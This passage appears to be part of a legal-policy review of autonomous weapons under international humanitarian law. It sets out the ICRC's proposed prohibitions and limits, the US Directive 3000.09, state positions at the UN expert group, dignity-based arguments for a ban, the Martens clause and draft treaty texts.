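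Controls on the weapon itself limit what it can attack, where, for how long and with how much force. They include fail-safes, such as a mechanism that makes the weapon return or destroy itself when it leaves its area. A narrow target profile helps, but only if the objects that match it are reliably military objectives. A warship remains a military objective throughout a mission, but a bridge may stop being one, so a weapon that recognises bridges perfectly could still attack one unlawfully.

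Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. A navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and soldiers on land can put up fences and warning signs. Militaries already use such measures around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. These measures work poorly in towns, where an attacker can rarely keep civilians out.

The third group concerns the interaction between people and the machine. Operators need a view of the target and its surroundings, a working communication link, enough time to react, and a way to override or switch off the weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

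people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One vehicle with one payload needs three people. Twenty such vehicles would need 41, which removes much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive.

When one group of measures is weak, the others need to be stricter. If the enemy can jam the radio link, the commander cannot count on stopping the weapon and needs tighter limits on its targets and flight time. A weapon that attacks people needs human supervision in almost any setting, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded in a moment, and fences and target profiles do not detect the change. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues found no single combination of measures that suited every case. iPRAW adds that confining a weapon to a small area for a short time, which it calls "boxed autonomy", reduces the damage that unpredictable behaviour can do but does not make the system itself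 more predictable.

Some experts at the workshop behind the report thought that better technology could eventually remove the legal need for most human control during an attack. Others thought that IHL would require human judgement however good the technology became. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum for now, but they would disagree about whether a measure was still required once a machine could reliably do without it. Agreement between governments on a list of precautions is therefore poor evidence that they agree on the legal reason for it.

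### What the ICRC wants in a treaty

Since May 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt new binding rules. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other covers weapons that people design or use to apply force against human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) proposed four kinds of limit:

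- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on human-machine interaction, to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention

The 2025 position paper repeats this scheme and adds a limit on the number of engagements, as well as a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where supervision is not feasible.

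The legal derivation supports some of these proposals more strongly than others. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows closely from the rule against weapons whose effects the user cannot limit, but its boundary is uncertain. Paul Scharre predicted to Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's ideas, the debate would turn to what counts as "unpredictable". The 2025 paper does not settle this. Its legal analysis is most persuasive on systems that keep learning after an attack has begun, but its recommendations give weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as an example of likely unpredictability, without limiting this to systems that keep learning. A military could freeze an image classifier before deployment and test it thoroughly in the conditions where it will operate. Operators might then be able to predict the system's effects well without being able to explain its individual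 outputs. If the legal duty is to foresee and limit effects, the demand for explanation exceeds that duty, except where operators need explanations to predict the effects.

The ICRC's legal objection to autonomous weapons that target people is that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which their use would not carry a significant risk of violations. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to aim it. The ICRC adds that using swarms of such weapons could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, if the weapons cannot recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. Because a high risk of violations leaves room for exceptions, the ICRC also relies on ethical objections, including the argument from human dignity, to justify a complete ban.

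The limits on targets and situations clearly go beyond present law. Today a commander may attack a house that enemy troops are using, and may accept some expected civilian harm if it is not excessive. Under the ICRC's proposed treaty, no autonomous weapon could attack that house, or any target with civilians nearby. The ICRC defends the target limit as a way to reduce error. A weapon programmed to hit trucks that soldiers have taken over could kill civilians fleeing in similar trucks, while one that listens for a particular type of submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship.

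The ICRC openly wants more than the existing rules provide. It writes that IHL "does not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits already follow from it. A treaty would record what the ICRC thinks the law already requires and also add new limits. Combining the two weakens the ICRC's legal argument, because a government that rejects a new limit can more easily present all the limits as optional.

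### A separate duty, or the old ones in other words?

The ICRC insists that human control is not a new rule. But if control over effects means only what distinction, proportionality and precautions already require, then anyone who follows those three rules has exercised enough control, and the term is redundant. Any further requirement would need a basis in treaty or customary law, and the ICRC has not identified one.

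The best reply accepts that human control is not a separate duty but denies that the restatement is empty. A duty includes whatever is needed to perform it. Drivers who must stop at red lights may not drive blindfolded, even if no traffic law mentions blindfolds. Similarly, someone who must weigh expected civilian harm may not choose a weapon that makes that harm impossible to forecast. Because the rules on attacks depend on what the attacker expects, a commander who launches a weapon with no idea what it will hit has already broken the law, even if by luck it destroys only the radar. Describing the duty as control gives lawyers something they can check in a weapons review or an attack plan before anyone is hurt.

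This reply establishes that a person must be able to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, but not that a person must assess each target, so it falls short of what many supporters of human control want. The ICRC allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks", as long as people determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. Someone who believes that IHL governs only effects could accept that wording and still argue that a commander makes the required human assessment by judging, from knowledge of the area and the test results, that the weapon's own classification of targets is reliable enough for the attack.

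The ICRC argues that deciding whether an object is a military objective is a legal judgement that a person must make. Article 57 gives this some support, since it requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets. But it does not prohibit them from using instruments to do so, and soldiers have long relied partly on radar and sonar. The argument from existing law is therefore strong for requiring human control over an attack's effects, but weaker for barring machines from classifying targets. This distinction matters a great deal when the possible target is a truck or a person, but hardly matters for an incoming missile, which is a military objective whoever identifies it.

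The ICRC also appeals to what states say and do. The GGE agreed in 2019 that human judgement is "essential" for complying with IHL, and 70 states jointly made a similar point at the UN in 2022. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under supervision. Such practice helps form customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law obliges them to, and they may have other reasons, such as to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. At the September 2026 session, the ICRC said that the control measures in the draft text were all required, and Canada replied that it did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations.

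Older weapons treaties offer evidence for both sides. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because their victims set them off. The 1907 limits on drifting sea mines and a 1996 CCW protocol's requirement to fence and monitor some landmines show that states have long treated loss of control over a weapon's effects as a legal problem. But the general ban on indiscriminate attacks already covered landmines in 1996, and governments still found it necessary to specify in a treaty what soldiers had to do about them.

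## The view that existing law is enough

Those who think IHL needs no new rules rely on the same articles as the ICRC and agree with much of its reading. They accept that the law's duties fall on people, and that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit must not launch it. But they regard human control as only one means of obeying the rules, and they see nothing in the law that forbids another means, such as a more accurate machine, if it works as well.

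### Conduct and expected effects

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, set out the legal argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), soon after campaigners began calling for a ban. They separated the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if, in every setting, it either cannot be aimed at a military objective or has effects that cannot be limited. On this reasoning, a machine that cannot tell a tank from a tractor would be unlawful to use beside a farm road, but a commander could lawfully send it against a tank column in an empty desert. Its poor recognition limits where people may use it but does not justify banning it everywhere.

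Schmitt and Thurnher then considered each rule on attacks in turn. To meet the rule of distinction, engineers could program a weapon to hold fire unless its confidence in a target passed a set level, which could be stricter than a soldier's because a machine has no life to protect. On proportionality, American forces already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian harm, and a computer could run it. Military advantage is harder to compute because it depends on how the wider battle is going, so people would set in advance the most civilian harm they would accept for each type of target and revise the figure as the battle changed. The rule on precautions includes a duty to choose the feasible weapon that best spares civilians, which may rule out an autonomous weapon in one attack and require it in another.

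Suppose the commander in the earlier example had a munition that could detect people near the radar truck, and set it to break off if it detected more than two. The commander would then have made the value judgement, leaving the munition only to count people. But the figure is right only while the radar matters as much as it did at launch. If the air force cancels the raid that the radar threatened, destroying the radar gains much less, and two deaths may become excessive. A munition without a radio link would strike anyway. If people have to keep the figure up to date, such a weapon may operate out of contact only for a limited time, and in practice that restriction comes close to the ICRC's control over effects.

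Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, focused more on policy. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argued that autonomy arrives in small steps. Software first steers a weapon, then suggests targets, then selects them when the crew has too little time to do so. They saw no obvious step at which to impose a ban, and thought a ban would mostly restrain the states that obeyed it. They proposed instead that states gradually develop common standards under existing law, through weapons reviews, published policies and shared practice.

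### Would better machines spare civilians?

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. Anderson and Waxman pointed out that machines have no such feelings and need not shoot first in self-defence. If autonomous weapons eventually hit the wrong target less often than people do, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that using the weapons would have prevented.

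The United States made this argument to the GGE in a 2018 working paper. It listed five ways in which new technology could help civilians:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better forecasts of an attack's effects
- automated identification, selection and engagement of targets
- less need for troops to fire at once in self-defence

The argument remains American policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cites precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as one reason to adopt military AI faster.

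Only the fourth benefit depends on letting a machine select the target. A military could have the others while a person still decided on each strike, so the fair comparison is between an autonomous weapon and a person with the same sensors and software. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that in 2009 radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have prevented this, but he opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

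His story shows that there is an option between the unaided soldier and the autonomous weapon. It does not prove that human judgement is safer, because it is one case and shows a person failing despite every advantage. The middle option is unavailable when the enemy jams the radio link or the attack leaves no time for a person to decide. The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is strongest in those situations, because the alternative may be unguided artillery.

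The total harm also depends on how often militaries attack:

strikes on wrong targets = number of attacks × share that hit the wrong target

Suppose crews hit the wrong target in 4% of attacks and a machine does so in 2%. Crews would make four such strikes in a hundred attacks. If cheap machines led the military to attack three hundred times, the number would rise to six, although each attack would be safer. The American paper argued from examples of technology, not from measured rates of civilian harm, so it establishes neither the error rate nor the number of attacks. It gives a good reason not to ban a weapon before anyone knows how well it performs. But a weapon's accuracy does not determine whether the law requires a person to judge an attack.

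### The American directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. As internal policy, it binds the American armed forces but gives other states no rights. Michael Horowitz, who had written about meaningful human control with Scharre, oversaw the revision. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

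The main requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 American paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. On the American reading, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually.

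Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also requires the military to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and gives no figure for those levels.

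American officials and commentators have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 the Pentagon told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, and *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, had already pointed out that it was missing from the earlier version. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes the standard as requiring that people can understand, intervene in and override a system. The directive does incorporate a principle that people should be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways. However, it permits weapons that, once activated, attack without further intervention, and it defines only "operator-supervised" weapons by a person's ability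 to stop individual attacks.

The 2023 text also closes the gap that UNIDIR noticed in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons. An operator must now select individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

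Several kinds of weapon are exempt. Applied to familiar examples, the rules give these results:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone missile fired at a truck that the crew has picked | No | An operator selects the target |
| Phalanx, supervised, on a ship with a crew | No | It defends people on board against incoming missiles |
| The same gun, supervised, on a deployed ship without a crew | No | The 2023 text also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
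| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Harpy | Yes | It selects and attacks targets without supervision |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment |

The exempt weapons still need a legal review and approval through the ordinary procurement process. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities at all. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the law of war or the separate requirement for a legal review.

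It is hard to tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not disclose which weapons they had reviewed since the revision.

The policy became less settled in 2026. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But in late March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 directive as current policy. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In a letter to the defense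 secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

### Different reasons for the same conclusion

Governments that resist new binding rules have different reasons. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions at the CCW conference in November 2026. This fits its domestic policy, which describes good practice in some detail and which the government is free to change. In 2023, the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which other governments could endorse. It has therefore been willing to put standards in writing, and objects mainly to a binding obligation.

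Russia told the same conference that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In a 2019 paper, Russia had said that each state should decide what form human control takes. Defence interests are a reason to avoid new limits, but they do little to show that the existing ones are adequate. The rules on attacks already allow for military advantage and for what is feasible in combat.

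At the GGE's September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel maintained that existing IHL is sufficient, and that human control is a possible means of complying with it but not a rule in its own right. It objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers could take it to mean continuous human control over a weapon in operation, though it acknowledged that other readings were possible. It preferred "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan a mission and activate it.

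Israel also wanted to delete a clause requiring people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL, and to require only that the use comply. This goes further than its point about continuous control. Proportionality depends on what the attacker should expect, so someone has to form an expectation before launch. Israel's position is easier to defend if it meant only that no one need assess each engagement after activation, but the deletion would also remove the mention of the assessment before launch.

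India has been more concerned with the scope of any new text and where states negotiate it. In 2023 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the work belonged in the CCW. According to the UN transcript of the GGE's September 2025 session, South Korea named India, the United States and Australia among the states that opposed referring to "development and use" throughout the text. These views do not depend on Israel's theory of human judgement or on machines being more accurate than soldiers.

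### Judgement carried out through control

The United Kingdom takes a middle position. It told the September 2026 session that the essential thing is human judgement about an attack's anticipated effects, a requirement it derived from Article 57. Armed forces carry out that judgement through "measures of control", which they can apply to the weapon's users, the weapon itself or the place where it operates, at different stages of the weapon's life. Human mechanisms are only some of the controls the law may require.

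Under this approach, the commander in the radar truck example would decide what harm to expect and whether it is acceptable. A boundary programmed into the munition, a time limit and a rule against striking when people are near would put that decision into effect. Britain agrees with Israel that control need not be continuous or manual. Unlike Israel, it wanted the text to connect every measure of control to a legal judgement made by a person. Japan supported the idea.

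Pakistan warned that if only the judgement has to be human, and not the control, a government could claim that a machine controls itself. Finland gave some support to this worry at the same session when it said that an autonomous weapon's software could abort an attack after a person no longer could. This would be a useful safeguard, and the British approach would allow it. But the software can abort only for reasons that people have given it and that its sensors can detect. The judgement has to cover what the sensors will miss, and the British formula works only if the commander knows the weapon well enough to make that judgement.

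### If the law is enough, why not write it down?

A government that already plans to foresee a weapon's effects, limit its area of operation and stop it when necessary would seem to lose little by agreeing to a text that requires this. The coalition Stop Killer Robots made a version of this argument in September 2025. It conceded that IHL does not explicitly mention human control, but said autonomy is why states need to spell out the requirement now. The ICRC added in 2026 that the proposed measures set no specific thresholds and reflect how militaries already use weapons.

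The best reply is that a text can add duties while appearing only to restate them. Norway, for example, wanted to limit how many targets a weapon may engage before a person authorises it again. That limit would be sensible for a munition searching a town, but a ship under attack by twenty missiles could be sunk if its gun had to stop after ten. Israel therefore wanted the listed measures to be examples that users may apply where appropriate. Wording is another worry. Australia considers "meaningful human control" too vague to guide anyone, and an opponent could use a vague term to condemn weapons that comply with every existing rule.

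These are good arguments against imposing the same checklist on every weapon, but they are much weaker against a short statement of principle. Norway proposed such a statement, based on an Irish draft. Its text said expressly that constant direct control was not required. People would have to make the judgements that IHL requires and be able to apply the results to the weapon, including when changing circumstances call for a new assessment. Singapore had objected that the Irish draft seemed to imply constant control, and Norway replied that people need to be able to apply their judgements to the weapon only when the law requires a judgement. Finland shared Singapore's concern about the Irish draft but suggested deleting a few words to address it. A state can also agree to write a rule on control without thinking that one already exists. Australia did not regard "context-appropriate human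 control and judgment" as an existing norm either, yet it accepted the phrase as a compromise.

The American directive also weakens the claim that written requirements are unworkable. It sets general standards, exempts certain defensive weapons and allows waivers in emergencies. In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed putting the human judgement standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. In the same draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently did not think these requirements would prevent the military from using it.

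A treaty is harder to change than a directive, so a government that expects rapid technical progress has reason to be cautious about a treaty's details. For other states, the weakness of relying on national policy is that it can be changed so easily, since an American president can order a revision within 90 days.

States that rely on the existing rules also disagree about what those rules require. This matters to a commander about to launch a munition that can stay in the air for nine hours, who would need to know whether measures taken before launch are enough. Pakistan argued that a commander who diligently predicts lawful results might satisfy some of the proposed wording even if nobody could constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 and said that an assessment before activation will sometimes, but not always, be enough. Israel wanted the text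 to recognise that measures taken before use can suffice.

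## The view that some autonomous weapons must be banned

Supporters of a ban would forbid a munition to select people as targets even if it could tell soldiers from civilians better than any person can. People who think existing law is enough would have no legal objection to such a munition, and a commander who knew how it performed in similar places could also meet much of the ICRC's test of control over effects. Many supporters of a ban doubt that such a munition is possible, but their most ambitious argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it is always right about whom the law allows an attacker to kill.

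### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur who called for a moratorium, set out this argument in his 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. He first conceded that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, and that there might even be a duty to use them if they obeyed IHL better than soldiers do.

Heyns then asked whether it would be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. If so, he argued, no level of technical performance could justify the weapons. He thought a human should make the decision and bear moral responsibility for each death, including the deaths of enemy soldiers. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality", so a machine can match a person to a target profile without understanding the life it is about to end. Heyns also pointed out that the law sets only a minimum. A soldier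 may spare an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill, but a machine built to meet that minimum would never do so.

Asaro (2012), a philosopher who co-founded ICRAC, put the argument in legal terms in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* by comparing the decision to kill with a trial. Due process gives the accused a right to have people consider the case and whether the rule fits it. A program that reached fewer wrong verdicts than a jury would still deny the accused that right. He argued that people likewise have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged it legitimate "in each and every case". An officer may delegate the decision to a subordinate, who is also a responsible agent, but not to a machine.

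The comparison with a trial is weakest for enemy soldiers. IHL allows an attacker to kill them because of their status, even while they sleep, and gives them no right to have their individual conduct considered. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are wounded, but better sensors might in principle detect surrender or injury. Asaro's claim that IHL already contains the duty he proposes is therefore hard to defend for combatants, though his moral case for a new rule does not depend on it.

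### Shells, mines and radar crews

An obvious objection is that an artillery shell does not grasp the value of a life either. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, developed this objection in ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post that gives her own view. If dignity comes from people's capacity to make their own choices, as accounts influenced by Immanuel Kant hold, then a missile or a piloted drone destroys that capacity as completely as an autonomous weapon does. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an affront, but then so would being killed by a virus. Pop concluded that the debate should avoid the word "dignity" until people agree on what it means. Sharkey (2018) also found that other weapons compromise dignity, and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

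The best reply is that the argument concerns the decision to attack rather than the weapon. A shell understands nothing, but the gunner does, and the gunner chose to fire it at those particular people. After someone launches a munition that searches for people to attack, no person chooses which people it attacks.

This answers the objection for a rifle or a piloted drone, but less well for artillery. Gunners who shell a wood may know only that enemy troops are in it. A commander who sends a munition into the same wood to attack anyone carrying a rifle in the next ten minutes has thought about much the same group of people. The two cases become less alike as the munition is given a larger area and more time. The argument from dignity therefore gives clearer support to strict limits on how far the choice of victims may be removed from a human decision than to a ban on every weapon that selects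 people.

Supporters accept that the argument also condemns mines. Asaro calls mines precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns says landmines were banned partly because they act without a human decision. But the 1997 ban covers only anti-personnel mines, and its campaigners mainly cited the civilians whom mines kept maiming long after wars ended. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states have accepted a principle about dignity.

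Another difficulty with banning only weapons that target people is that weapons that target objects can also kill people whom no one has considered. A Harpy homes in on a radar's signal, but it would also kill the crew of the truck carrying the radar. Their deaths would be as unconsidered as those of infantry killed by a weapon that targets people. There are still good practical reasons to treat the two cases differently. A weapon that looks for human shapes could mistake a farmer for a soldier, while one that looks for radar signals would not, and a target profile can miss the ways a person on foot surrenders. But both reasons concern mistakes, so better technology could weaken them.

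### If machines made fewer mistakes

Opponents of a ban say it would lead to more civilian deaths once machines make mistakes less often than people. Asaro replies that any system good enough to replace a person's judgement is also good enough to advise that person. That reply fails when the radio link is jammed and the only choice is between an autonomous weapon and a cruder one. If the cruder weapon would kill twelve civilians and the autonomous one eight, anyone who would forbid the autonomous weapon on principle has to accept four more deaths.

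Supporters of a ban can also dispute claims about total deaths. Heyns argued that even if each war killed fewer people, wars might kill more people overall, because governments may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. Human Rights Watch told delegates in 2025 that proponents of cluster munitions had often described them as safe to use against tanks in a desert, and that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE, that developers can reduce bias in algorithms but cannot eliminate it. The coalition wants to ban weapons that target people partly so that such bias can never determine who is killed.

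These are serious reasons for caution, and the history of cluster munitions shows that promises about where a weapon will be used are not always kept. But these reasons are predictions, and better evidence could overturn them. Only the argument from principle applies however accurate the machines become, and following it would mean more deaths whenever the machine is the safer choice.

### The Martens clause

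The Martens clause offers a way to connect such moral objections to the law. It is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, and its modern version is in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty are still protected by principles of international law derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

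Davison of the ICRC wrote in the UNODA volume that the Martens Clause prevents anyone from assuming that whatever the law does not explicitly forbid is allowed. He also pointed to evidence, including open letters from AI researchers, that weapons that put force beyond human control cause deep discomfort, which he treated as a matter of public conscience. Heyns went further and read the clause as prohibiting weapons that run counter to public conscience. If he is right, autonomous weapons that kill people could already be unlawful without a new treaty.

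In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the "continuing existence and applicability" of the Martens Clause "is not to be doubted" and that the clause had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the Court used the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, not as a prohibition in its own right. It found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or customary law. It concluded that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

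The proceedings also showed why lawyers disagree about the clause. Britain argued that it cannot make a weapon illegal by itself, so critics have to identify a customary rule that does. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued in a dissent that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience have legal force of their own. The wording favours Shahabuddeen, because it lists humanity and conscience beside custom, and they would add little if only custom counted. Britain's reading fits better with how international law normally develops, because states become bound by what they agree to or practise as law. There is also no agreed way to find out what the public conscience dictates, and an opinion poll, an open letter and a UN vote could each support a different conclusion.

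It is also debatable whether autonomous weapons are a case that no treaty covers, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to them. A supporter of a ban can reply that those rules mostly protect civilians, and that no treaty specifies who or what may decide to kill an enemy soldier.

The Court did not outlaw even nuclear weapons on the basis of the clause alone, so the clause works better as a reason to negotiate a ban than as proof that one already exists. Austria used it this way after hosting a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. The chair's summary, included in a collection of government submissions from the United Nations (2024), describes the clause as recognising that law can develop in response to public concerns.

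### What a treaty would forbid

Campaigners have narrowed their demands. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* describes the aim of the campaign launched in 2013 as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using any fully autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2021) instead asked for a treaty that would ban systems that target people and use other prohibitions and regulations to preserve meaningful human control. It wants the treaty to cover policing as well as war. In 2025 it said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", which would be hard to reconcile with a munition that circles for hours.

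*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by Argentina and ten other states, is a complete text for a new CCW protocol. It would prohibit developing, possessing, transferring or using an autonomous weapon if both its autonomous functions were designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and its use would violate the principles of IHL or "the dictates of public conscience". Read literally, the ban would cover a perfectly accurate weapon only if its use violated those dictates, so the draft would bring the uncertainty of the Martens clause into the treaty. Another clause of the same article would still require states to keep meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomous functions.

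The draft defines that control as including the ability to deactivate a weapon or abort its operation. A Phalanx with an attentive operator could meet this part of the definition, but a Harpy that nobody can recall could not. The draft has no separate ban on weapons that target people.

The sponsors revised the draft in 2023. Their summary in the UN collection describes a simpler test, which would prohibit weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, including those whose operation people cannot predict, explain or trace. Other systems would need rigorous testing, human oversight and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Austria, which was not a sponsor, proposed a different test for weapons that attack people.

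| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2021 | Systems that target people, and others as needed to preserve meaningful human control | Remaining systems, to preserve that control |
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | Systems designed for attacks outside meaningful human control, if their use also violates IHL or public conscience | All weapons with autonomous functions |
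| Austria, 2024 | Systems whose effects people cannot adequately predict, explain or control, and systems that target people in a way that violates dignity, humanity or public conscience | All other autonomous weapons |

Austria's wording leaves open whether a weapon could target people without violating their dignity. A government that wants a complete ban can answer that none could, while a government that doesn't want one can read the wording as a condition that some weapons will meet. Argentina's support for Draft Protocol VI, which it co-sponsored, also has limits. In a separate 2024 submission, it wrote that no measure should restrict states' right to develop, acquire or use autonomous technologies, and that regulation should include non-binding instruments such as codes of conduct.

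### The precedent of blinding lasers

States have banned a weapon before its use became widespread. In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently or transferring them to anyone. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the November 2026 conference, presents the protocol as proof that early action works. China, which opposes blanket bans, has also proposed the protocol as the model for an instrument against "unacceptable" lethal autonomous weapons.

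The precedent shows that states can regulate a weapon before seeing what it does in war. It also shows that the CCW can produce a ban that major military powers accept, since the United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol. In other respects it is a poor match for autonomous weapons. The protocol concerns one injury that doctors can recognise, whereas autonomy is a way of choosing targets, and a soldier's wounds do not show whether a person or a machine chose him. Heyns had already warned that clear lines are hard to draw because the technology develops gradually and combines components that have many other uses.

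Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers. They kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol does not cover blinding that is incidental to a lawful use of lasers. Autonomy, by contrast, lets a weapon react faster than a person and keep working without a radio link. The ICRC also says that autonomous weapons are already spreading fast, so it is too late to ban many of them before deployment. The comparison with blinding lasers fits best for weapons that target people, because a ban on those would leave missile defences and anti-radar munitions in service.

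### A ban without the main producers

None of the largest military powers sponsors Draft Protocol VI, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Asaro replied to this kind of objection that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but made both harder to produce at a profit and to use without repercussions. A ban can therefore affect states that have not joined it. A ban is less reliable when a member feels threatened by a neighbour that never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine ban.

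UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric have tried to persuade the military powers to support a treaty. In their first joint appeal, which UN News (2023) reported, they described machines targeting humans autonomously as a moral line that no one should cross, and asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. In a second appeal in August 2026, which the ICRC published, they warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing that line and asked states to begin negotiations.

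Both appeals called for a combination of prohibitions and restrictions rather than a ban on every autonomous weapon. The second named the CCW's review conference in November 2026 as the clearest path to a binding instrument. The main producers take part in the CCW, so a ban adopted there would be more likely to bind them, but any one of them could block it because the CCW decides by consensus.

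## What states agreed at the UN by November 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took almost nine years to agree on a detailed text. In 2019, two years after its first meeting, it adopted eleven guiding principles that governments on every side of the dispute could accept, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. In November 2023 the CCW's member states gave the group the harder task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the nature of that instrument (UN, 2025). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or in a document with no legal force.

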